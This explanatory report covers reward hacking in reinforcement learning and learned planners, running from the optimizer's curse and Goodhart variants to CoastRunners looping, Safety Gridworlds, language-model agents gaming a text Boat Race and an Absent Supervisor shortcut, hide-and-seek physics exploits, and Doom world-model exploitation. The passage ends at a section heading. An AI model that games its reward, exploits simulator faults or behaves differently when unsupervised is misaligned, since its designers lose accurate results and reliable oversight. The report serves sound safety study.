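# Unintended high-reward pockets in reinforcement learning: why planners exploit them and how planners can be kept to safe behaviour

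## How a planner comes to prefer a plan nobody intended

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. Designers choose the reward so that maximizing it means doing the job they have in mind. Agents trained this way have outplayed the best humans at Go and chess, but some agents have settled on a small set of states or plans that gave very high reward for reasons their designers never intended. Engineers have seen this in video games, simulators and physical robots, and a stronger search for high-reward plans often makes it more likely.

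### States, rewards and returns

A household robot has to clear a mug off the living-room floor. At each time step, the *state* describes where the robot and the mug are and whether the gripper is open. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or closing the gripper, which leads to a new state. The usual formal description is a Markov decision process. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) define it with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a), a transition function T(s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1.

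Somebody has to turn "tidy up" into a reward that a computer can calculate. Suppose a camera on the ceiling watches the floor, and the robot earns 1 point each time the mug passes out of the camera's view. This rewards the robot for putting the mug in the cupboard, as intended, but also for pushing it under the sofa. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, gives a similar example in which a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

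The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose carrying the mug to the cupboard takes five steps. With γ = 0.9, a point on the fifth step counts for 0.9⁴, so this plan has a return of about 0.66. Shoving the mug under the sofa takes two steps and returns 0.9. The robot can get an even higher return by repeatedly dragging the mug out and shoving it back, which earns a point on every second step. The return of that plan is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Even with an endless supply of mugs, a robot that put one away properly every five steps would get a return of only about 1.6.

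A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. A mug in plain sight on the floor earns no reward at that moment, but because value includes future rewards, the state has a value of 4.7 under the shoving policy and 0.66 under the cupboard policy. The learning algorithm compares these two values. The designers would instead compare the *true return*, which is the return under the objective they meant, in the real room. The cupboard plan's true return is still 0.66, while the sofa plans' is zero. The camera reward is a *proxy*, a measured objective that the agent optimises in place of the intended one.

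### Policies and planners

One of the two common ways to turn a reward into behaviour is to train a policy, usually a neural network, over many trials. The training algorithm makes an action more likely when it led to a higher return. Once training ends, the network maps the current state to an action without comparing possible futures.

A *planner* does its searching at run time. It generates candidate sequences of actions, predicts the states that each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. Most robot planners then carry out only the first action, look at where the robot has ended up, and search again. (Sampling-based planners, a common kind in robotics, draw their candidates at random around a starting guess.)

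A planner needs a way to predict the next state and a way to rate it. A chess program gets both from the rules of chess. A robot in a living room has no such rules, so engineers often fit one or both parts to data. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A *scorer* is a learned reward model that rates states or plans, typically trained on people's judgements of which of two clips shows better behaviour. A *learned planner* is a planner that uses a world model, a scorer or both.

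Training and planning overlap in practice. An engineer can train a policy entirely inside a world model, so that all the searching happens during training and the finished policy never plans. For this report's purposes, the two differ mostly in when the search happens. Both try many candidates (policies in training, plans in planning), score them and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Search strength* is how hard a method searches for a high score. It rises with more candidates, more training, or a lower "temperature", which makes a sampling planner favour its top-scoring plans more strongly.

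### What counts as a pocket

A *high-reward pocket* is a small region of states or plans that scores far above its surroundings for a reason the designers did not intend. The loop with the mug is one. The robot gets no reward for most of what it can do in a living room, a little for a few sensible actions, and seven times as much for this odd routine beside the sofa.

A pocket is easily confused with a local peak, a much older problem in optimisation, but stronger search affects the two differently. Suppose that the robot has six mugs to put away and carries them one at a time, although a tray stands on the table. Small changes to its routine only slow it down, so a weak search stops at this local peak. A stronger search would find the tray and improve the result by both the proxy and the designers' own standards. With a pocket, a stronger search raises the proxy return but lowers the true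 return. An engineer who responds to disappointing behaviour with more computation will therefore fix the problem if the cause is a local peak, but worsen it if the cause is a pocket.

A plan that scores highly for a reason nobody foresaw does not exploit an unintended pocket if it achieves what the designers wanted. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, though convention allows that move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues recount that some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. But the move helped AlphaGo win, which was both the program's objective and what its designers wanted. A remedy that forbids all unusual plans would have forbidden this move too.

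### Four places where one can lie

The mug loop comes from an error in the *written reward*. The camera works and the robot's predictions are right, but the rule the designers wrote gives points for the loop. In the best-known case of this error, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, a racing boat scored highly without finishing the course.

A pocket can also lie in the *environment or simulator*. Here the reward may be exactly what the designers want, but the environment permits something they thought was impossible. If a simulated gripper can pass through a cupboard door, the robot can put the mug away without opening the door. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this kind of exploit, in which the agent breaks the intended constraints of its training environment, from gaming the reward.

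With a learned planner, the error can also lie in the *world model* or the *scorer*. The world model may predict that a mug tossed from across the room will land upright on the shelf, perhaps because no mug in its training data was ever thrown. The planner then prefers throwing. Arumugam and colleagues call the general failure, in which a planner tunes its behaviour to its model's errors, "planner overfitting". Even if the world model is accurate, the scorer may be wrong. A scorer trained only on tidy rooms with the robot parked in the corner might give a high score to any room with the robot in the corner.

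How a fault can be detected depends on where it is. A pocket in the world model becomes apparent as soon as the robot acts and doesn't receive the predicted reward, but by then the mug is already broken. A pocket in a simulator keeps producing high reward for as long as the agent stays in the simulator. If the fault is in the written reward or the scorer, predicted and received reward match every time, so someone has to look at the room to find the problem.

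### Why search ends up there

A plan's score is its true return plus an error, so a planner that picks the highest score favours plans with a high true return and also plans with a large error in their favour. Underrating a plan does harm only if the plan was unusually good, because the planner drops it, but overrating a plan can move it to the top of the ranking, where the planner will act on it. Learned parts make this worse because they are most accurate near their training data, and nothing keeps a search for extreme scores near that data.

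Arumugam and colleagues prove a bound that shows the trade-off. Let a planner choose the best policy, by its imperfect model, from some limited set of policies. Compared with the best policy of all in the real environment, it loses at most the sum of two amounts:

- the true value given up by looking only within that set
- twice the largest gap, for any policy in the set, between its value in the model and its value in reality

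Enlarging the set can only shrink the first amount, because a better policy may become available, and can only increase the second, because the model can be wrong about more policies. The bound limits how bad the result can be, but it does not prove that a wider search will do harm. Their experiments on small, randomly generated problems are consistent with this trade-off. They had the planner assume that a fixed share of its actions would be random, which makes it hard to tailor a policy to the model's errors. Moderate randomness gave the best results in the real environment, and the best amount fell as the model had more data to learn from.

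### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that analysts who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Since the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the most positive error, and its estimate is 0.85 on average.

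If a planner chooses among 256 plans, all truly worth 0 and scored with the same kind of error, about six will score above 2, and the chance that none does is roughly three in a thousand. The plan with the highest score will appear to be worth about 2.8. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, to about 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. For normally distributed scores, it grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N, where N is the number of plans. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses this rate in its analysis of robot planners.

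Real differences between the options weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own results gives the figures for three options whose true values lie some distance apart. At a separation of 1, as large as the standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At a separation of 3 the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper had put the disappointment at a separation of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

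A planner can also gain from search even when the plan it picks is worth less than its score. Suppose that the 256 plans do differ, with true values spread around 0 with standard deviation 1, and that the scoring error has the same spread. The highest-scoring plan then has a score of about 4.0 and a true value of about 2.0, which is still 2.0 better than the average for a plan picked at random. On these assumptions, more search still helps.

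Noise does make a planner's choices worse when some scores are less certain than others. The blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you* that a charity can rank above a better one simply because its estimate is more uncertain. Suppose a planner must choose between one well-understood plan that is truly worth 1 and scores exactly 1, and 255 poorly understood plans that are truly worth 0. The highest-scoring of the 255 will appear to be worth about 2.8, so the planner will practically never choose the good plan.

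Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind, and moves noisier estimates further. If the true values of the poorly understood plans are spread around 0 with standard deviation 0.5, and the scoring error has standard deviation 1, each estimate should be multiplied by 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or one fifth. The apparent value of 2.8 then falls to 0.56, so the planner chooses the plan worth 1.

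### Noise, and proxies that break

That correction works because the person applying it knows how the errors are distributed. Now suppose that one plan in every 1,000 scores 50 but is truly worth −20, while the rest are still truly worth 0 and scored with a standard normal error. The scorer is as good as before on 99.9% of plans, and an engineer who checks 100 plans at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of the overrated ones.

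The chance that N random candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, and whenever one is present it wins.

| Candidates | Apparent value of the winner, ordinary noise only | Chance of at least one badly overrated plan | Average true return of the winner, with overrated plans possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% | −0.2 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 23% | −4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% | −12.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% | −20.0 |

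A planner that considers only ten plans is nearly safe here because it searches so little. It becomes less safe if it replans at every step. Ten new candidates at each of 150 steps make 1,500 in total, and if overrated plans turn up at the same rate throughout, the chance of finding at least one is 78%.

The two situations correspond to two of the categories in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

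The optimizer's curse is an instance of *regressional* Goodhart. In their simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. They regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild, as the earlier figures suggest, because a high proxy value still goes with an above-average goal value.

The overrated plan is closer to *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough over the range it was fitted to, as a straight line fits the flat part of a curve, but selection moves to where the neglected terms matter. Learned world models and scorers are clearly vulnerable to this. In the second,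 the relationship itself changes past some threshold. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, which changes the relationship between measured wind and storm damage beyond that point.

The amount of harm depends on how common large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Long tails, where very large discrepancies are rare but not vanishingly so, favour the harmful outcome. The plan that scores 50 crudely represents such a tail.

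*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, using Bayesian reasoning, and extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. In principle, Bayesian reasoning would deal with both. A designer who knew that one plan in 1,000 gets a false score of 50 would treat a score of 50 as a warning and discard the plan. But a designer seldom knows this before the planner has found such a plan. Correcting for ordinary noise gives little protection, because it cuts the score of 50 to a fifth, which is 10 and still well ahead of every other plan in the list.

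Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Manheim and Garrabrant name two more categories, causal and adversarial, and note that the forms often occur together. The robot with the mug is arguably closer to what they call metric manipulation, a causal effect, since it directly changes what the camera can see without changing how tidy the room is. For a planner, the distinction between noise and a broken proxy matters most, because it bears on whether more search will help.

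The cases start with games, where anyone can inspect the reward and the rules, and the false points are easy to find. The next case is an agent trained to play *Doom* inside a learned model of the game, where the fault is in the world model. A theorem then addresses when imperfect models can be exploited and how far ahead it is safe to plan. The case after that is a robot planner that searched against human preferences, where the pocket is in the scorer. The cases of navigation agents and a robot hand involve simulators whose physics differed from the real world's. The report then covers three kinds of proposal for constraining a planner: limits on how far it may depart from a trusted policy, filters that override its unsafe actions, and penalties for danger within the planning itself.

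## Game agents that circled for points and broke the physics engine

*CoastRunners* is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The game gives no points for progress towards the finish, but people who play it understand that the aim is to win the race. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect this aim well enough to serve as a reward, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

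OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, without finishing the race.

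This pocket arose from the course layout as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. An engineer who checked only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem.

### How large a finishing bonus would have to be

An obvious repair is to add a bonus for finishing. Some invented numbers show how large it would have to be. Suppose that each circuit of the lagoon takes 20 steps and earns 3 points on the last of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a return of

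3 × (0.99¹⁹ + 0.99³⁹ + 0.99⁵⁹ + …) = 3 × 0.99¹⁹ / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 13.6

A boat that skips the targets and crosses the line at step 100 receives the bonus multiplied by 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. Racing is therefore the better plan only if the bonus exceeds about 37 points, more than twelve times what one circuit earns.

The figure is sensitive to the discount factor. At 0.999, the loop is worth about 149 and the bonus has to exceed 164, because the agent gives more weight to later circuits. With no discounting and no time limit, no finite bonus would be enough.

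Even a large enough bonus for finishing may have no effect on training, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to reach the finish at least occasionally before the bonus can influence it. It will hit a target or two almost at once. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice known as *reward shaping*. DeepMind (2020) describes the *CoastRunners* targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best.

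### Intermediate rewards that cancel around a loop

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be the boat's distance along the course. For every move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

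F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), this is the change in potential. If the potential is the number of buoys the boat has passed, sailing from the third buoy to the fourth earns 1 point and drifting back loses 1 point. A full circle earns nothing in total, whatever route the boat takes.

With discounting, the cancellation happens over the whole path. For a boat that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

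(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term, so only the potential of the starting state remains, provided that the potentials stay within fixed limits. Every policy starts from the same state, so the extra reward changes all their returns by the same amount without changing their ranking. If the episode ends, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero, or the agent would also gain or lose reward depending on where it stopped. The agent gets useful feedback at every step, but circling earns it no more extra reward in total than any other plan.

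Suppose the designers offer a finishing bonus of 20 points at step 100, which is worth about 7.4 when discounted to the start. With the targets in place, circling in the lagoon is worth more, at 13.6. If the designers replace the targets with a potential based on progress, finishing is still worth 7.4 and circling is worth nothing, apart from the constant −Φ(s₀) added to both.

But if the potential were added and the targets kept, circling the lagoon would still earn more than finishing the race, by the same margin. The method preserves the original reward's ranking, even if that ranking is wrong. OpenAI's agent trained on the game's own score, so the targets were the original reward, and somebody would have had to write a reward for finishing before shaping could help. Shaping also doesn't help if the fault is in a simulator or a learned scorer.

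### The agent that parked

The cancellation is a problem in tasks where the designers want the agent to keep circling. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, consider a robot whose simulator is accurate in some regions and unreliable in others. They want to use the simulator to train a fixed policy that will later collect real-world data along the edge of the reliable region, where new observations are informative and the robot can still recover.

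A natural approach is to give more reward for states near that edge. The agent then goes to the edge and stops, a behaviour called "parking". One point on the edge already gives the maximum reward, so the agent gains nothing by visiting the others.

Rewarding steps towards the edge doesn't solve this. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that a reward built only from the gradient of the uncertainty, the direction in which it rises fastest, adds up to zero along any path that stays on the boundary. It also adds up to zero around any closed loop, much as it does with Ng, Harada and Russell's potentials. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards movement along the boundary, so the agent earns points for circling. In a two-dimensional navigation task, an agent trained with both terms travelled along the boundary and still headed for its goal. This was a proof of concept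 that used a formula for the uncertainty, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### The boat race as a safety test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the *CoastRunners* problem into a test small enough to analyse by hand. Its suite consists of tiny worlds made of square cells. Each world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want.

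In the Boat Race world, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. Arrow tiles alternate with plain ones around the track, so an agent gains a net 1 point every two steps whether it sails clockwise around the track or steps on and off the same arrow tile. Either strategy earns 50 points after 100 steps, but only sailing around the track makes the progress that the hidden performance function measures.

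Leike and colleagues note that this reward isn't potential-based, since stepping back off the tile does not cancel the points. A potential that depended only on the boat's position would not work either. It would give no net reward for circling, but also none for a full lap of the course, since both end where they began. The state would have to include the number of laps completed.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms on the suite. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure in the worlds where the two differed. The researchers acknowledge that judging an agent by a hidden measure may seem unfair, because the agent receives no information showing that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn points.

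A language model that has read about races may still fail to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave the models the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but not the goal or the reward. In one 50-step episode, GPT-5-mini only moved between two cells after step 36, although it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred the task from the grid and completed laps.

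| Agent in the text version of Boat Race | Reward received | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | about 22 | near 0 |

The poor results without training are weak evidence of exploitation. An agent that had found the loop early would have earned close to 25 points in 50 steps, whereas Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost almost 20. It mostly played badly by both measures. Telling it the goal helped, but it still did worse than the Thinking model, which was not told the goal.

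The last row is much clearer. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored near the floor, with no comparable gap between reward and performance. After training, models of every size stepped back and forth on a single arrow tile, though the largest model's run stopped before it had fully converged.

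Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. A language model is competent enough to find the nearest source of reward immediately, and training reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried a lap. This explains how the models came to the loop, but they also had nothing to gain by leaving it, because laps earn no more than stepping back and forth.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes that left the reward unchanged, mostly in another of the worlds, Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. They assigned credit to individual steps, prompted the model to explore, extended its record of past moves from two steps to ten, and rewarded randomness in its outputs. The exploration prompt delayed the unsafe strategy but did not prevent it, and a strong reward for randomness made the outputs incoherent. The shortcut earns the most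 reward when the supervisor is absent, so better exploration is likely to find it. The models tested are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the results don't show how those would play.

### Hide-and-seek with faulty physics

The boat races had a sound simulation but the wrong reward, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had roughly the opposite problem. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. The rewards described hide-and-seek fairly well. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step game, the seekers could not move and neither team received this reward.

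The earliest exploit arose because the initial versions of the playground had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won because they had a head start. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. In the published version, the penalty is −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

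With the boundary in place, the two teams went through a series of strategies, each a response to the one before.

| Games played in training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
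| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to reach the forts |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes before building a fort |

Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, but seekers then learned to "box surf". A seeker would drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. A real person can't move a crate across a room by standing on it and pulling, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, and any box they were holding moved with them.

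The hiders also exploited the physics engine to keep ramps from the seekers. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The reward did not distinguish this from dragging a ramp to the edge and locking it, which served the same purpose within the rules. The published accounts give no episode count for this exploit or for running away.

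Whether these exploits did harm depends on what the researchers wanted. The seekers that surfed did find the hiders, so the reward was correct. Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six stages of strategy they set out to study, but also list it with the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. It does little harm to an experiment on inventiveness, but someone who wanted the seekers' skills for a physical robot would have spent much of the training on a manoeuvre that a robot can't perform.

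The hiders partly corrected the surfing problem themselves by learning to lock the boxes. But their reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock every box.

### Capability thresholds

Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after ramp locking, which suggests that an environment can seem sound until agents become capable enough to find its fault. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them and evaluated the agents by a separate true reward.

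They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the policy network, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude. They also varied the length of training in *Riverraid*, the precision of actions in traffic, and the amount of infection testing in the epidemic, where more testing gave the agent better information.

Larger networks led to a lower true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In their clearest example, an automated car has to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective included short average commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies merged and slowed the traffic slightly, but policies above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

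To see why stopping earns more, suppose that there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, it travels at 25 metres per second and the others slow from 30 to 28, so the average speed is 27.85. If it stops on the ramp, the average is 28.5. The average time to travel a kilometre is about 36 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, the average is about 47 seconds once it has waited five minutes, and keeps rising without limit as it waits. However long the wait, the stopped car lowers the average speed by only a twentieth of the highway speed.

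Small improvements in merging would produce gradual changes in both rewards. Stopping altogether is a different strategy, which may be why the true reward fell so suddenly. Someone extrapolating from the true reward for the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

Most of these proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked. Of the four tasks, only the merging task with average speed as its proxy showed a negative correlation. Agents also exploited proxies that had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, although the correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies early in training.

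The diabetes and epidemic results are less persuasive than the car on the ramp. In the diabetes task, the larger policies reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward counted the expected cost of treatment. Many patients would pay for the lower risk. In the epidemic task, the larger policy introduced restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse because the true reward included a penalty for the political damage of imposing rules before people could see the danger. Both results show that an agent will neglect whatever the proxy omits, but whether the outcome was worse depends on the researchers' choice of true reward.

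One *Riverraid* experiment gave the opposite result. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. More capable agents shot less but survived much longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, and they earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

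### When patching is enough

In most of these cases the researchers noticed the exploit, changed the reward or the environment, and trained again. This can work well. A simulated boat on fire harms nobody, and anyone who watches the agent play for a few minutes will see the problem. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing *Pokémon Red* that was rewarded for seeing new screens, so it stood watching animated flowers and water. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

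Somebody has to watch what the agents do, as with the robot and the mug. Jakob Foerster, who helped create a set of combat tasks in *StarCraft II*, told Dharna and colleagues that his team saw rewards rising and believed training was going as planned until they looked at the agents' behaviour. Automatic monitoring was a poor substitute in Pan and colleagues' experiments. They compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, using three ways of measuring the difference. Given one good and one bad policy chosen at random, each method rated the bad one as more suspicious less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where guessing would give 50%.

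A patch also removes only the exploits that somebody has found. Agents in the *StarCraft* tasks let enemy shields regenerate to earn points for damaging them again. After the designers patched this, agents ran out of the area where they had control so that the game's built-in AI would fight for them. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, an agent that was supposed to find a character called the Oracle ate a hallucinogenic monster on the first level and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not discovered this trick.

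A patch that removes the cause of an exploit lasts longer than one that removes a single instance. If the three targets were moved out of the lagoon, the boat could still circle any other group of targets. A potential based on progress would make all such circling worthless, provided that finishing has its own reward. In hide-and-seek, a rule that agents can push only against the ground would prevent surfing on any object, whereas hiders have to lock the boxes again in every game.

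Patches are also less reliable when the search continues after the last one. Engineers can test a finished policy in the conditions where they will use it, but a planner searches every time it acts, so it may find a new pocket long after testing has ended. More computing power or a larger network may also expose new pockets, and the thresholds in Pan and colleagues' experiments are a good reason to repeat the tests whenever search strength increases. If a policy is first tried on a physical robot, discovering an exploit may mean a collision, and patching it afterwards is no longer easy.

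OpenAI suggested ways to avoid relying on a hand-written score. The boat could have learned from demonstrations by people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course, or from human ratings of its races. It might also have learned from many similar games that the point of a race is to finish. OpenAI did not test these ideas in the 2016 post, and warned that a neural network that learned a reward in this way could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that matched no sensible goal.

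Learned components are harder to fix. An engineer who finds a flaw in a hand-written simulator can correct the code, but a learned world model, such as the one in which researchers trained a *Doom* player, has no single line to correct. The engineer has to collect more data, retrain the model or restrict the agent's search.

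## A Doom player trained inside a learned model of the game

In *Take Cover*, a scenario based on the video game *Doom*, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. An agent earns 1 point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 consecutive games. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for this task without letting it practise in the game itself.

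They first had a program play 10,000 games with random actions and recorded every frame and action. They then trained two neural networks on these recordings, a compressor and a predictor. The compressor reduces each frame to 64 numbers. The predictor takes the compressed frame and the player's action and gives probabilities for the next compressed frame and for whether the player dies. It also keeps a *hidden state*, a memory of the game so far that it updates at every step.

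The predictor can then stand in for the game. A third part, the controller, chooses an action, and the predictor draws the next frame at random from its probabilities. This repeats until the predictor predicts that the player has died. The controller only multiplies the compressed frame and the hidden state by a set of 1,088 weights, while the other two parts have about 6 million weights between them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that survive longest in the predictor's version of the game and generates variations on them. Their best controller survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, compared with 820 for the leading entry on a public leaderboard.

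### Fireballs that never formed

Their first controllers were less successful. In some imagined games, the agent moved so that the monsters never fired. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. Nothing a player does in the real *Take Cover* has this effect.

The researchers wanted the player to survive, and the reward measured exactly that. The fault was in the predictor, which only approximates the game and doesn't even keep the number of monsters constant. The controller had found movements that made the predictor give fireballs a very low probability. This is called *model exploitation*, because training selected a policy that benefited from errors in the world model but was worse in the real game.

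The hidden state made such movements easier to find. A human player sees only the screen, but the controller also received this hidden state, the memory used by the predictor to generate what would happen next. The controller's actions also changed that memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

Withholding the hidden state would have weakened the controller. In a separate car-racing task, where the controller trained in the real environment, it averaged 632 points and wobbled on corners when it was given only the compressed frame. It averaged 906 when it was also given the hidden state.

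### Making the imagined game less predictable

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the predictor. Its output is a mixture of several bell curves, and different curves can represent different events, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. A setting called the *temperature*, written τ, controls how often the less likely curves come up. It raises each curve's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. (It also makes each curve wider or narrower.)

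Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10%. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2%, and at 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion. At 1.15 it rises to 13%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
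|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Leaderboard's best | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum there, so this row is stronger evidence that the model no longer resembled the game than that the controller had found a clever exploit. The controller trained in that model did slightly worse in the real game than random actions.

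At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, because the modelled game had become harder than the real one. Its fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Dodging still works under these conditions, but a trick that relies on an exact sequence of predictions is likely to fail.

At a temperature of 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, and its score in the real game only just passed the threshold of 750. But its results were more consistent than at 1.15. One standard deviation below the average is 614 steps at 1.30 and 536 at 1.15, so someone who cared most about avoiding bad games might prefer the higher temperature.

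Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing in the real game, because scores in the model fall as the temperature rises and don't show that 1.15 is better than 0.5 or 1.30. A team that couldn't test its agents safely would have had to guess which temperature to use.

### A lander and a ball in a cup

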